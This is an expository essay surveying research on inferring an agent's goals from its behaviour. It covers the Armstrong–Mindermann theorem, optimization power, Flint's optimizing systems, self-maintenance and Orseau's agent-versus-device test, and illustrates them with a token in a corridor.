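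Write K for description length. Any program for a compatible pair becomes a program for the policy once someone adds the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward function". So for every compatible pair,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

Going the other way, a few lines of code turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner simply runs the policy. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy would take, and adds a planner that picks the largest number. The anti-rational pair puts a minus sign in front of both. Hence

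K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + another small constant

Together, these inequalities imply that each degenerate pair is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, whatever the policy. This overhead hardly matters for a human's policy, which would take an enormous number of bits to write down, but it is significant for the token, whose whole policy is "push right". We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about such simple systems.

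By the same reasoning, negating both the planner and the reward function adds only a fixed number of bits to the pair's description, so the pair containing a person's true reward function and the pair containing its exact opposite have descriptions of comparable length.

The argument depends on using a programming language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a very long program. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

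Pairs of comparable length can also have very different probabilities. Under a simplicity prior, a pair that is 10 bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. A fixed overhead can therefore produce a strong preference between a reward function and its negative. However, the size and even the direction of that preference depend on the language, so the prior is not guaranteed to favour the true pair.

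Other measures of simplicity work no better. Penalising long running times doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, because running it takes about as long as running the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, since each degenerate pair has one part with almost no complexity. If the two parts must be equally complex, a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others can meet the requirement.

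To show that a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable pair, meaning the one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, to be much longer than the minimum. They conjecture that it is and give three arguments in support.

A reasonable pair must contain precise information about every bias. In one experiment on anchoring, thinking about the last digits of a social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to give the strength of the effect for each product and each person. The degenerate pairs need no such information, because they treat the system as either never wrong or always wrong.

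Much of that information is not in the policy. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. A particular division of behaviour into wants and mistakes therefore carries information about whoever made it. The third argument is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one. This suggests that no such rule exists but does not prove it.

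The conjecture is plausible for people but much less so for a simple machine, whose goal and faults might take only a few lines to describe.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about the reward function, the planner or both that the observer can't deduce from observations, and uses to identify the good ways of dividing a policy into wants and mistakes. One example is that people are usually close to rational. Another would be that a choice someone later regrets was probably a mistake.

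Observation can't supply such assumptions because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. An observer who already knows the whole policy can't be surprised by anything the system does, so nothing it does can favour one pair over another. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The left-hand side has no value until the observer chooses P(p), the prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

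Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The paper takes this as evidence that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. These shared assumptions explain why the participants in Baker's experiments could agree about a dot in a maze. The theorem rules out inferring goals from behaviour and simplicity alone, but it does not establish how few further assumptions an observer would need.

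### Learning the bias from data

One response is to learn the planner instead of writing it down. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, represented the planner as a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. They trained it on the behaviour of simulated people with various biases in small grid worlds.

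When they fitted the planner and the reward function together with no further assumptions, they got the result the theorem would suggest. Shah told Filan that the two parts together reproduced the behaviour, but that an agent optimising the inferred reward function earned roughly zero true reward on average, about the same as an agent optimising a random reward function would have earned.

The researchers therefore assumed in every version that the same planner operates in all similar environments. In one version, they also assumed that people are nearly optimal, and trained the network to plan perfectly before adjusting it to fit the observed behaviour. In another, they also assumed that the observer already knows the reward function for half of the tasks. The network learned the biases from those tasks, and the researchers then kept the network fixed while they inferred the reward functions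 for the rest.

Learning the planner sometimes gave better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planning algorithm with a trainable network reduced accuracy by far more than this improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, the best approach would combine flexible learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

Better networks might reduce the loss of accuracy, but they wouldn't remove the added assumptions, which are normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The second version requires knowing what people want in half of the tasks. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets should be worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility. But this assumes that people treat probabilities rationally, and many don't, as in the Allais paradox.

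### Watching a system that is still learning

A system may also make mistakes because it hasn't yet found out what it likes. For example, a viewer may try several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that sees such a learner's actions but not its rewards. What the predictor can infer depends on how the learner improves.

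Suppose the only information available to the predictor is that the learner's average regret per step shrinks to zero. The predictor can then learn the best action by always guessing the learner's latest one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret of these guesses exceeds the learner's by at most 1. In an environment with many states, the excess is at most the number of states.

The predictor can't learn how much the learner values actions it doesn't take. A learner that takes the same action at every step might value that action at 1 and the others at 0, or it might value all actions equally. Its regret is zero either way. Whatever the predictor guesses, it will be wrong by a fixed amount at every step in at least one of these cases, so its total error grows in proportion to the length of the run.

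A learner that chooses by the Boltzmann formula reveals more, provided its reward estimates converge to the true values. The predictor counts how often the learner takes each action and infers the differences in reward from those counts. The early counts are misleading, but later ones gradually outweigh them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows with the square root of time, the predictor's grows only slightly faster, so its average error per step tends to zero. They conjecture a similar guarantee for predicting the probabilities of the learner's eventual choices.

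These guarantees hold because the mistakes fade. The predictor treats whatever the learner eventually stops doing as an error and whatever persists as a preference, which is again a normative assumption. This assumption fits the film viewer well, but it would lead the predictor to mistake the token's fault in cell 4 for a preference, because that fault never fades. The positive result for Boltzmann learners also requires the predictor to know β. The paper acknowledges that the Boltzmann model does not capture the limits on human reasoning, since a perfectly Boltzmann learner would have to estimate the value of every action exactly.

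### Looking inside the system

The theorem treats two systems with the same policy as the same system. An observer who can see how a policy works has more evidence, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a game of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has four tens, which is unlikely. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls.

Alice may want the money and think that she will win, because the cards make it improbable that Bob holds four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he does hold them. The two goals are opposites here, yet each leads a rational Alice to call. Her reasoning would differ, because if she wants the money she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob she estimates it from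 his behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

Armstrong later developed this idea into a proposal about people. We often picture a situation, real or imagined, and label some of its possible outcomes as better or worse. He suggested starting from these labelled mental models and combining them into a consistent set of preferences for each person. Two people who behave identically could then have different preferences.

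This approach replaces assumptions about the planner with an assumption that the labels express what the person wants. It also requires the observer to know what the internal states mean. The poker example is easy to follow because the variables in Alice's program have descriptive names, such as one for the probability of winning, but brain states have no names. Neuroscience can't yet find such models and labels reliably, and Armstrong has conceded that some of what he hoped for from neuroscience is closer to science fiction. Even with a complete map of Alice's brain, the observer would still have decisions to make. For example, when Alice imagines what Bob wants, her brain contains a model of Bob with its own labels, and the observer needs a rule for excluding them.

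## Goals as the outcomes a process steers towards

An observer can also infer a goal from where a process ends up, ignoring beliefs, choices and internal states, so the process doesn't need to involve a planner. If a process keeps producing an outcome that would otherwise be rare, that outcome is a natural candidate for its goal.

### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how strongly a process steers. The observer needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a measure, which gives each outcome a weight. The simplest measure weights them all equally. The observer then works out what share of the outcomes are at least as good as the one the process reached, and converts that share into bits:

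optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

Hitting a target that covers half of the possibilities takes 1 bit, and hitting one in a million takes about 20.

Suppose the token in the corridor prefers cells further to the right. It ended in cell 5, the best of the five, so the share of cells at least as good as its final cell is 1/5 and its optimization power is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If it had stopped in cell 4, the share would have been 2/5 and its optimization power about 1.3 bits.

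The same run gets very different figures under other orderings and measures.

| Outcomes and their weights | Preference | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five final cells, equal weights | further right is better | 1/5 | 2.3 |
| Five final cells, equal weights | any cell except cell 1 | 4/5 | 0.3 |
| Five final cells, equal weights | further left is better | 5/5 | 0 |
| Final cell after six random pushes from cell 2 | further right is better | 7/64 | 3.2 |
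| Whole run of six random pushes from cell 2 | more steps in cell 5 is better | 1/64 | 6 |

The last two rows compare the token with one that pushes at random. Of the 64 possible sequences of pushes, seven end in cell 5, but only one spends four steps there. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calls such a baseline the default distribution, which can also represent what would happen if the agent did not act. A token that did not act would stay in cell 2 and never reach cell 5, so relative to that baseline the token's optimization power is infinite. Optimization power also depends on the size of the space. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, a token that always pushes right would eventually score about 10 bits, although its rule is no more sophisticated than before.

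The measure also needs a preference ordering, which is what goal inference is supposed to find. Yudkowsky gave the example of a coin that lands in some random-looking pattern over 30 flips. A mind might have wanted that pattern, and if so, it exerted 30 bits of optimization power. He answered that a statement of what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, should shorten the description of what happens by more than the statement's own length. Specifying one pattern takes about 30 bits, which cancels the gain. "It prefers cells further to the right" is short, and it predicts where the token will go from other starting cells. Yudkowsky added that there should be no better description that doesn't mention a goal, so a coin that always lands heads does not "want" to land heads.

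A reader of the post objected that the measure considers only how surprising an outcome would be without optimization. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there is no optimizer, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the outcome both with and without an optimizer, and the number of bits gives only the probability without one.

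### Flint's optimizing systems

Yudkowsky's measure applies to an outcome that has already occurred. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint considered what happens when someone interferes with the process. He defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, even if it is disturbed along the way. A configuration is an arrangement of everything in the system. Flint called the small set the target set and the larger one the basin of attraction. In dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, such a target set is called an attractor.

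In the corridor, the basin is all five cells and the target set is cell 5. If someone moves the token back to cell 1, it returns to cell 5 in four steps.

Flint's simplest case is a ball in a valley. The basin is every position in the valley, and the target set is the bottom. The ball still reaches the bottom if someone moves it within the valley or changes its speed, but not if someone reshapes it into a cube.

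Another example is a program that searches for the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. Each adjustment subtracts a thousandth of the slope, 4x(x² − 2). From a guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and later guesses continue down towards the square root of 2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed an important variable like this.

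The basin excludes some of the numbers the computer can represent, although Flint took it to include them all. From −1 the program converges to −√2, from 0 it stops immediately because the slope is zero, and from 30 it overshoots by more at every step. An observer who tested many starting values would find two targets, although the programmer wanted only one.

A tree growing in a sealed plot of land is also an optimizing system. The basin contains every configuration with a viable tree or seed, and the target set contains the many configurations with a full-grown tree. Cutting off a branch changes the final arrangement of branches but doesn't stop the growth, and a tree cut at the base may grow a new trunk.

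Billiard balls bouncing around a table do not steer towards a particular outcome, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not either, because it does not return to its old orbit after a push.

### The target set as a goal

Flint's definition does not require the observer to divide a system into an agent and an environment. Suppose a robot must get the ball to the bottom of the valley. The observer treats the valley, ball and robot as one system and asks where it tends to go. In this example, the robot is clearly the part that does the optimizing, but it is hard to say which part of the tree does. The DNA is one candidate, but every cell has a copy, and the DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree's supply of water and energy. Flint calls a system dualistic if it divides clearly into an agent and an environment.

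The observer still has to choose where the whole system ends and which variables describe it. Suppose ten lamps hang above the corridor and all go out after the token's first step. Each lamp can start on or off, so there are 5 × 1,024 starting configurations but still only one final configuration. The ratio of basin to target has grown from 5 to 5,120, or from 2.3 bits to 12.3, without any change in the token.

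If the target set is the goal, it corresponds to a utility function that assigns 1 to every configuration in the set and 0 to all others. This suits a thermostat or a tree better than a person who wants to make money, because no amount of money would complete that person's goal. Flint acknowledged that this case has a continuous gradient and no fixed point. A utility function with more than two values could represent the gradient, but would bring back the problem that any behaviour fits some utility function.

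Flint accepted that the ball qualifies as an optimizing system, though it has no beliefs and makes no choices, and treated optimization as a matter of degree. Gravity alone can't get the ball past a barrier, but a capable robot can lift it over, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance. That system is also fragile in new ways, because a change to a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it.

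A different small change could make the robot take the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target while leaving it just as robust. No such change would make a ball on its own roll to a different place. Retargetability is probably closer than robustness to what people mean by having a goal, because it suggests that something inside the system specifies the target separately from the means of reaching it. But the observer has to find the right change, which usually requires looking inside the system.

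The definition identifies goals with target sets, which in effect assumes that systems achieve what they want. Suppose the token wants food, which is in cell 1, but wrongly believes that the food is in cell 5. It goes to cell 5 and stays there, so the observer concludes that its goal is cell 5. Moving the token does not reveal the mistake, because it goes to cell 5 from every starting point. The observer also misidentifies the goal of the faulty token that turns back at cell 4, which appears to be cells 3 and 4 unless the token starts in cell 5.

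Some systems reach a target without having a basin. A program might find the lowest point of a function by solving an equation directly instead of repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites its answer, nothing corrects it, so the program fails Flint's test even though it solves the same problem as the search.

### Bottle caps and livers

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan criticised definitions that count a system as optimising a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle much more reliably than no cap or a loose one, so these definitions would count it as optimising for keeping the water in. Filan thought this was wrong because the cap is just a rigid object that someone designed for that purpose. He credited the example to Abram Demski.

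Filan did not find the lid example very compelling, since Yudkowsky's condition about simpler descriptions already excludes it. His second example was his liver, which is complex and hard to describe. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine the liver doing anything else that would make him much richer. Yet it seems absurd to say the liver is optimising his bank balance.

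One reader replied that the lid and the liver are both products of an optimizer, such as the lid's designer, and that the definition could apply to things downstream of one. Filan answered that the Earth's crust would then count as downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. The reader then added that the object must come causally after the optimizer. Another suggestion was that an optimizer must have some awareness of a system's state, at least two possible responses, and a link between the awareness and the responses that tends to raise the quantity in question. This excludes the lid, because it senses nothing, and stops the liver from counting as an optimizer of a bank account, because it responds only to the blood. However, it restores the division between agent and environment that Flint wanted to avoid.

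The lid fails Flint's definition because its basin is no larger than its target set. The lid does nothing to bring back a water molecule that is already outside the bottle. On the liver, he argued that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system that tends towards a high bank balance, but that there is no general answer to which part does the optimizing. He compared the question to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

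The answer about the lid is convincing. The answer about the liver is less useful for inferring goals, because we often want to know the goals of one part of a larger system. If two people share a room and disagree about whether the window should be open, the window may end up open. An observer could learn from this how the dispute ended, but not what each person wanted.

Filan later found counterexamples of the opposite kind. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts thought experiments about moral responsibility in which a person acts freely but something else would otherwise have caused the same result. Suppose a spring would carry the token to cell 5 if the token ever stopped pushing. The token would then end up there whether or not it pushed, so it fails the test that compares outcomes with and without it, although it steers exactly as it did before.

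Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings, so that someone could apply it without running the system. In a later review of his post, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

### Self-maintenance

Some biologists and complexity theorists count only certain attractors as goals. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, meaning one that lasts only while energy or matter flows through the system. He argues that this explains several familiar signs of goal-directedness, including reaching the same end from different starting points and persisting despite obstacles. This definition excludes the ball, which needs no supply of energy to stay at the bottom of the valley, but it still includes a flame, which needs a steady supply of fuel.

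López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that returning to a stable state is too weak a test for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour, but what counts as success for each has a different origin. A designer or user sets the thermostat's target. A cell builds and repairs the membranes and enzymes that keep it going, so some changes preserve it and others destroy it, whatever an observer thinks. They therefore define goal-directedness as a bias towards states or processes that keep this kind of self-maintaining organisation viable. External goal assignment and "mere relaxation to equilibrium" do not meet their condition. For agency, they also require the system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures.

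Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, look for the beginnings of goal-directed systems in networks of chemical reactions. They use a mathematical theory to identify self-maintaining networks, whose reactions replace whatever they use up and produce only substances already in the network. They define goals and perturbations for these networks without assuming a designer or a mind.

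This approach also provides a standard by which a system's behaviour can count as a mistake. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama base this standard on an organism's self-maintenance, whereas most work in their field bases it on evolutionary history. They treat particular goals as temporary attractors that serve this self-maintenance. A bacterium that swam towards a sweet substance it could not digest would reach its attractor but still make a mistake, which Flint's definition can't express.

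A stable form can depend on constant activity. In a growing neural cellular automaton, a type of computer simulation, identical cells on a grid follow one learned rule and together build a shape and repair it after damage. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) describes how the cells keep fluctuating around a recurring pattern once the shape is finished. The same activity maintains and repairs the shape.

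*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) studied moving patterns in Lenia, another simulated world that runs on a fixed rule. The researchers placed four kinds of pattern in ten environments containing blind regions, from which no information could reach the pattern, and started each kind in 360 different directions. Three kinds tended to turn away from the blind regions, although nobody had designed them to, and the fourth died on contact with a blind region.

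An observer might conclude that the three patterns' goal is to avoid blind regions, but Cool and colleagues suggest that the patterns' more fundamental goal appears to be preserving their own form. When the researchers blocked small areas within the patterns, the patterns changed direction greatly only during slow recoveries with severe distortion. The turning may therefore be a by-product of recovery. The patterns would probably not meet López-Díaz and Gershenson's stricter condition, because the programmers supply the rule that sustains the patterns, and the patterns do nothing to maintain that rule.

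López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a test of whether a system maintains itself. An experimenter disables a structure that the system seems to depend on and checks whether the system restores or replaces it without outside help. An experimenter could do this to a cell, but López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their measures as a first step towards an experimental programme. The result may depend on where the experimenter draws the system's boundary and how long they wait.

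Even a successful test would identify only the most basic goal, remaining viable. Two people who are equally good at staying alive may want very different things, and a person may knowingly die for a cause. The target-seeking torpedo of 1943 destroys itself when it succeeds, so self-maintenance gives it no goal of its own, yet assuming that its goal is to hit the ship would help predict its course.

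## Agent or mere device: comparing two explanations

Assuming that a torpedo has the goal of hitting a ship helps an observer predict its course. Whether the assumption improves prediction could be the test of whether the torpedo has that goal. To apply the test, the observer needs a way to measure the improvement and an explanation without goals to compare against.

### The message-length test

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky requires that stating a system's goal and power should remove more from the description than it adds. This condition applies minimum message length, a version of Occam's razor. It prefers the explanation that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits, counting the bits needed to state the explanation.

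If an explanation assigns probability p to an event, reporting that event takes log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose the token in the five-cell corridor pushes right ten times. Without any explanation, each push takes 1 bit to report, for a total of 10. If the sender first explains that the token's goal is cell 5 and that it errs one time in ten, each right push has a probability of 0.9 and takes 0.15 bits, or 1.5 bits for all ten. Stating the goal therefore shortens the whole message if it takes fewer than 8.5 bits. After 100 right pushes, the limit is about 85 bits.

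Yudkowsky compared this to a business transaction. An observer uses some of the evidence to establish that an optimizer exists, some to infer its target and some to infer its power. The observer makes what Yudkowsky called an epistemic profit only if these inferences then predict enough of the remaining evidence to make up for the evidence already used.

The token fails his second condition, that no description without optimization is better, because "push right" predicts the same ten pushes and is at least as short as "it wants cell 5". Yudkowsky expected the goal to be the better explanation when people can disturb a system so that they can no longer predict its steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome. For example, a commuter's path across a crowded station depends on everyone she meets, but her platform does not.

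In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) set a lower standard. He counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone can find that description. His example was six frames of 900 dots each, printed by one program that drew the same five black bars every time and added random noise, which in one frame hid the bars completely. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes far fewer if the noise is light.

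A real pattern in this sense need not be the best one. Dennett imagined two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Both make money, and Jones may make more because he can place bets faster. By this standard, "it wants cell 5" and "push right" can both describe real patterns in a long enough record of the token. Yudkowsky's second condition is more useful for deciding whether the token has a goal, because it compares the two descriptions with each other.

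### Agents and devices as rival hypotheses

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They assume that the observer has already identified the system and can see its inputs and outputs at each step. A device is a function that takes the history so far and gives the probability of each possible next output. An agent is described by the utility function it optimises in some environment. The agent may have an imperfect model of that environment and may improve it through experience.

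The observer doesn't know which device or which agent the system might be, and therefore averages over all the candidates in each class, weighted by their prior probabilities:

P(behaviour | device) = Σ P(d) × P(behaviour | d)

P(behaviour | agent) = Σ P(u) × P(behaviour | u)

The first sum runs over devices d and the second over utility functions u. Orseau and colleagues give the two classes a prior probability of one half each, so Bayes' rule becomes

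P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The second sum is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, except that the observer wants the total probability and not just the best reward function. To link goals to actions, Orseau and colleagues use an ε-greedy policy, which picks one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. Here ε is the error rate, unlike in the more common version, where the random action may also be the best one.

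The observer need not know ε. If every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and each step offers one best action and one wrong one, the probability of a run of T actions that includes k best ones is

1 / [(T + 1) × (number of ways to choose k steps out of T)]

For a token whose goal is cell 5, the probability of ten pushes to the right would then be 1/11, or 0.09. If the observer knew that ε was 0.1, it would be 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. One push to the left among the ten would reduce the first probability from 1/11 to 1/110.

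### Six runs in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that they moved up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons.

They considered four possible goals, one for each balloon, and calculated the best moves towards each from every position. A device could react only to its own last move and to what lay in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules that assign one move to each. Devices could also depart from their rules at random. The average over devices gives each move in a new situation a probability of 1/4. If the triangle repeats a move whenever that situation recurs, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 1/2, and so on, so a triangle with steady reactions soon takes little information to describe as a device.

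The table gives minus the natural logarithm of each run's probability under each class. Each point of difference between the classes multiplies the odds by about 2.7 in favour of the class with the lower value.

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
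| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

Orseau and colleagues explain that the slow route to the blue balloon still counts as evidence of an agent because the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the wasted steps. The log posterior they report for the wall run doesn't match their likelihoods, but the probability of an agent is negligible either way.

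Neither class explains the random run as well as giving every move a probability of 1/4, which would achieve a better score of 138.6. The method still gives a device a probability of 92 per cent because it can only divide belief between the explanations it includes.

The run with two destinations needed a different model of agents, one in which the goal may change, like the model that best matched people's judgements in two of Baker's experiments. The probability of a change at step t is 1/(t + 1), so changes become less likely as the run goes on. An agent with one fixed goal would have had a cost of 92.1 on this run, and the odds would have been about a trillion to one in favour of a device. When the goal was allowed to change, the odds were about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

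### The token as agent and as device

The corridor illustrates the comparison with only three candidates. The first is an agent that wants the token in cell 5. When pushing left and pushing right are equally good for the agent, it chooses each with probability one half. The second is a device that always tries to push right. Both the agent and this device err one time in ten. The third is a device that pushes at random. The token starts in cell 2 and is pushed ten times.

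| Explanation | Five cells, ten right pushes | Six cells, ten right pushes | Six cells, keeps returning to cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that wants cell 5 | 0.349 | 0.0000004 | 0.033 |
| Device that pushes right | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.0005 |
| Device that pushes at random | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the original corridor, the run is 357 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the random device. If these were the only two candidates and had equal priors, the observer would be 99.7 per cent sure that the token was an agent. But the device that pushes right explains the run just as well as the agent does. The two would still be equally good explanations after a mistaken left push, because both give it a probability of 0.1. In a similar case described by Abel and colleagues, a broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 degrees, and an observer can still describe it as having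 that goal.

Moving the right-hand wall back by one cell breaks the tie. If the token goes to cell 6 and keeps pushing against the new wall, the device that pushes right is nearly a million times as probable as the agent. If the token goes to cell 6 but returns to cell 5 each time, as in the last column, the agent is about 69 times as probable as that device, and its posterior probability among the three explanations is 96 per cent.

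Moving the target also helps distinguish an agent from a mere device. Suppose someone moves the food from cell 5 to cell 1. Each left push on the way there multiplies the odds that the token is an agent seeking the food, rather than a device that pushes right, by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The four pushes needed to reach cell 1 together multiply the odds by 6,561.

However, an observer who includes another device, with the rule "push towards the food", gets a new tie. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a tie too, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. The network plays well even without searching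 ahead, merely reacting to the board. But a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

### Priors and hypotheses

Giving agents and devices equal prior probability is a choice. The triangle's direct run to the magenta balloon is about 944 times as probable under the agents as under the devices, so an observer who started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 for agents would end at 49 per cent.

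The choice of candidates within each class can matter more. The run along the walls looks like a device's partly because the only goals available to the agents are the four balloons. Avoiding walls is not among those goals, although Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that it is a tempting description of the run. The agents also have the whole map and the best route to every balloon, while the devices react only to the cell in front and their last move. A device that could use its position might describe the direct run to the balloon much more concisely.

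The comparison also depends on how the agent is assumed to act on its goal. An ε-greedy agent is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one when both are available. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead uses the principle of maximum entropy to derive the Boltzmann model, in which worse mistakes are less likely. It also measures the extent to which a system optimises a goal, rather than identifying which goal it optimises.

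### Letting in every program

To avoid choosing the candidates by hand, we can include every computable device and weight them with a simplicity prior. This is called Solomonoff's prior, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. If the right device takes 20 bits to write down, encoding the record using predictions averaged over all devices takes at most 20 bits more than using that device's own predictions, however long the record is.

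That guarantee is about predicting the system, not classifying it. Orseau and colleagues point out that a universal prior over devices also contains an interpreter for agents, a program that takes a goal and works out the actions. Any agent can therefore be rewritten as a device at the fixed cost of the interpreter. If that cost is c bits, the devices together always give the behaviour at least 2^(−c) times the probability that the agents give it, and so

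P(agent | behaviour) ≤ 1 / (1 + 2^(−c))

The probability that the system is an agent can never exceed 99.9 per cent with a 10-bit interpreter, or 80 per cent with a 2-bit one, however long the observer watches. The length of the interpreter depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in planning command would make it very short.

The odds in favour of a device are similarly limited if the agents may have any computable utility function and some of them never err. A few lines of code can turn a deterministic device's rule into a utility function that rewards following the rule. Even a long record can then shift the odds by only a limited amount in either direction. The grid-world results were so decisive because Orseau and colleagues restricted both the agents and the devices they considered.

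They suggest using the speed prior, which also penalises a device for its running time, to weaken the limit on agents. But they don't penalise agents for the computation used in planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. As a possible remedy, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a utility function, which would reduce the weight of a 10-bit goal from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. They give no reason for doubling the penalty rather than tripling it.

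### Observers who never need the goal

Yudkowsky accepted that his second condition depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to consider the person's goals. Nozick imagined Martians with this ability, and Dennett imagined one of them in a prediction contest with a human. They watch Mrs Gardner take a phone call from someone who is bringing the boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only by calculating every event in between, including the car slowing down at a junction five miles away.

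The better description depends on what the observers have to report. The human needs far less information to report that the car will arrive with a bottle in it. If the task is to report the position of every particle, the Martian needs the full physical description anyway, and adding the driver's goal would make the message longer.

Dennett's example of a chess player in the Game of Life shows the difference between the length of an explanation and the effort needed to predict with it. The Game of Life is a grid whose cells switch on or off at each tick according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. Some arrangement of cells would form a computer that plays chess against itself. Anyone who knows the rule and the starting arrangement could work out every move by following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or could predict the next move by looking for White's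 best one. For an observer who already has the starting arrangement, knowing the goal adds no information about what will happen but greatly reduces the calculation needed to predict it. A simplicity prior that ignores running time does not count this reduction in the goal explanation's favour.

### The cost of the comparison

The comparison can take a lot of computation. Solomonoff's average over all programs is uncomputable, so any real observer has to approximate it. Even with a short list of goals, the observer must first find the best action for every goal in every situation that arises. After that, the work grows with the number of goals multiplied by the number of steps. In the grid world, letting the goal change multiplied the work by 50, because Orseau and colleagues then had to try 50 error rates.

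Finding the best actions is easy in a corridor but not in Go. An exact test of whether AlphaGo's network has the goal of winning would require the best move in every position it faced, and nobody knows all of those moves. An observer could use another strong program's moves instead, but some of the network's good moves might then look like errors. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

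### An answer relative to the hypotheses

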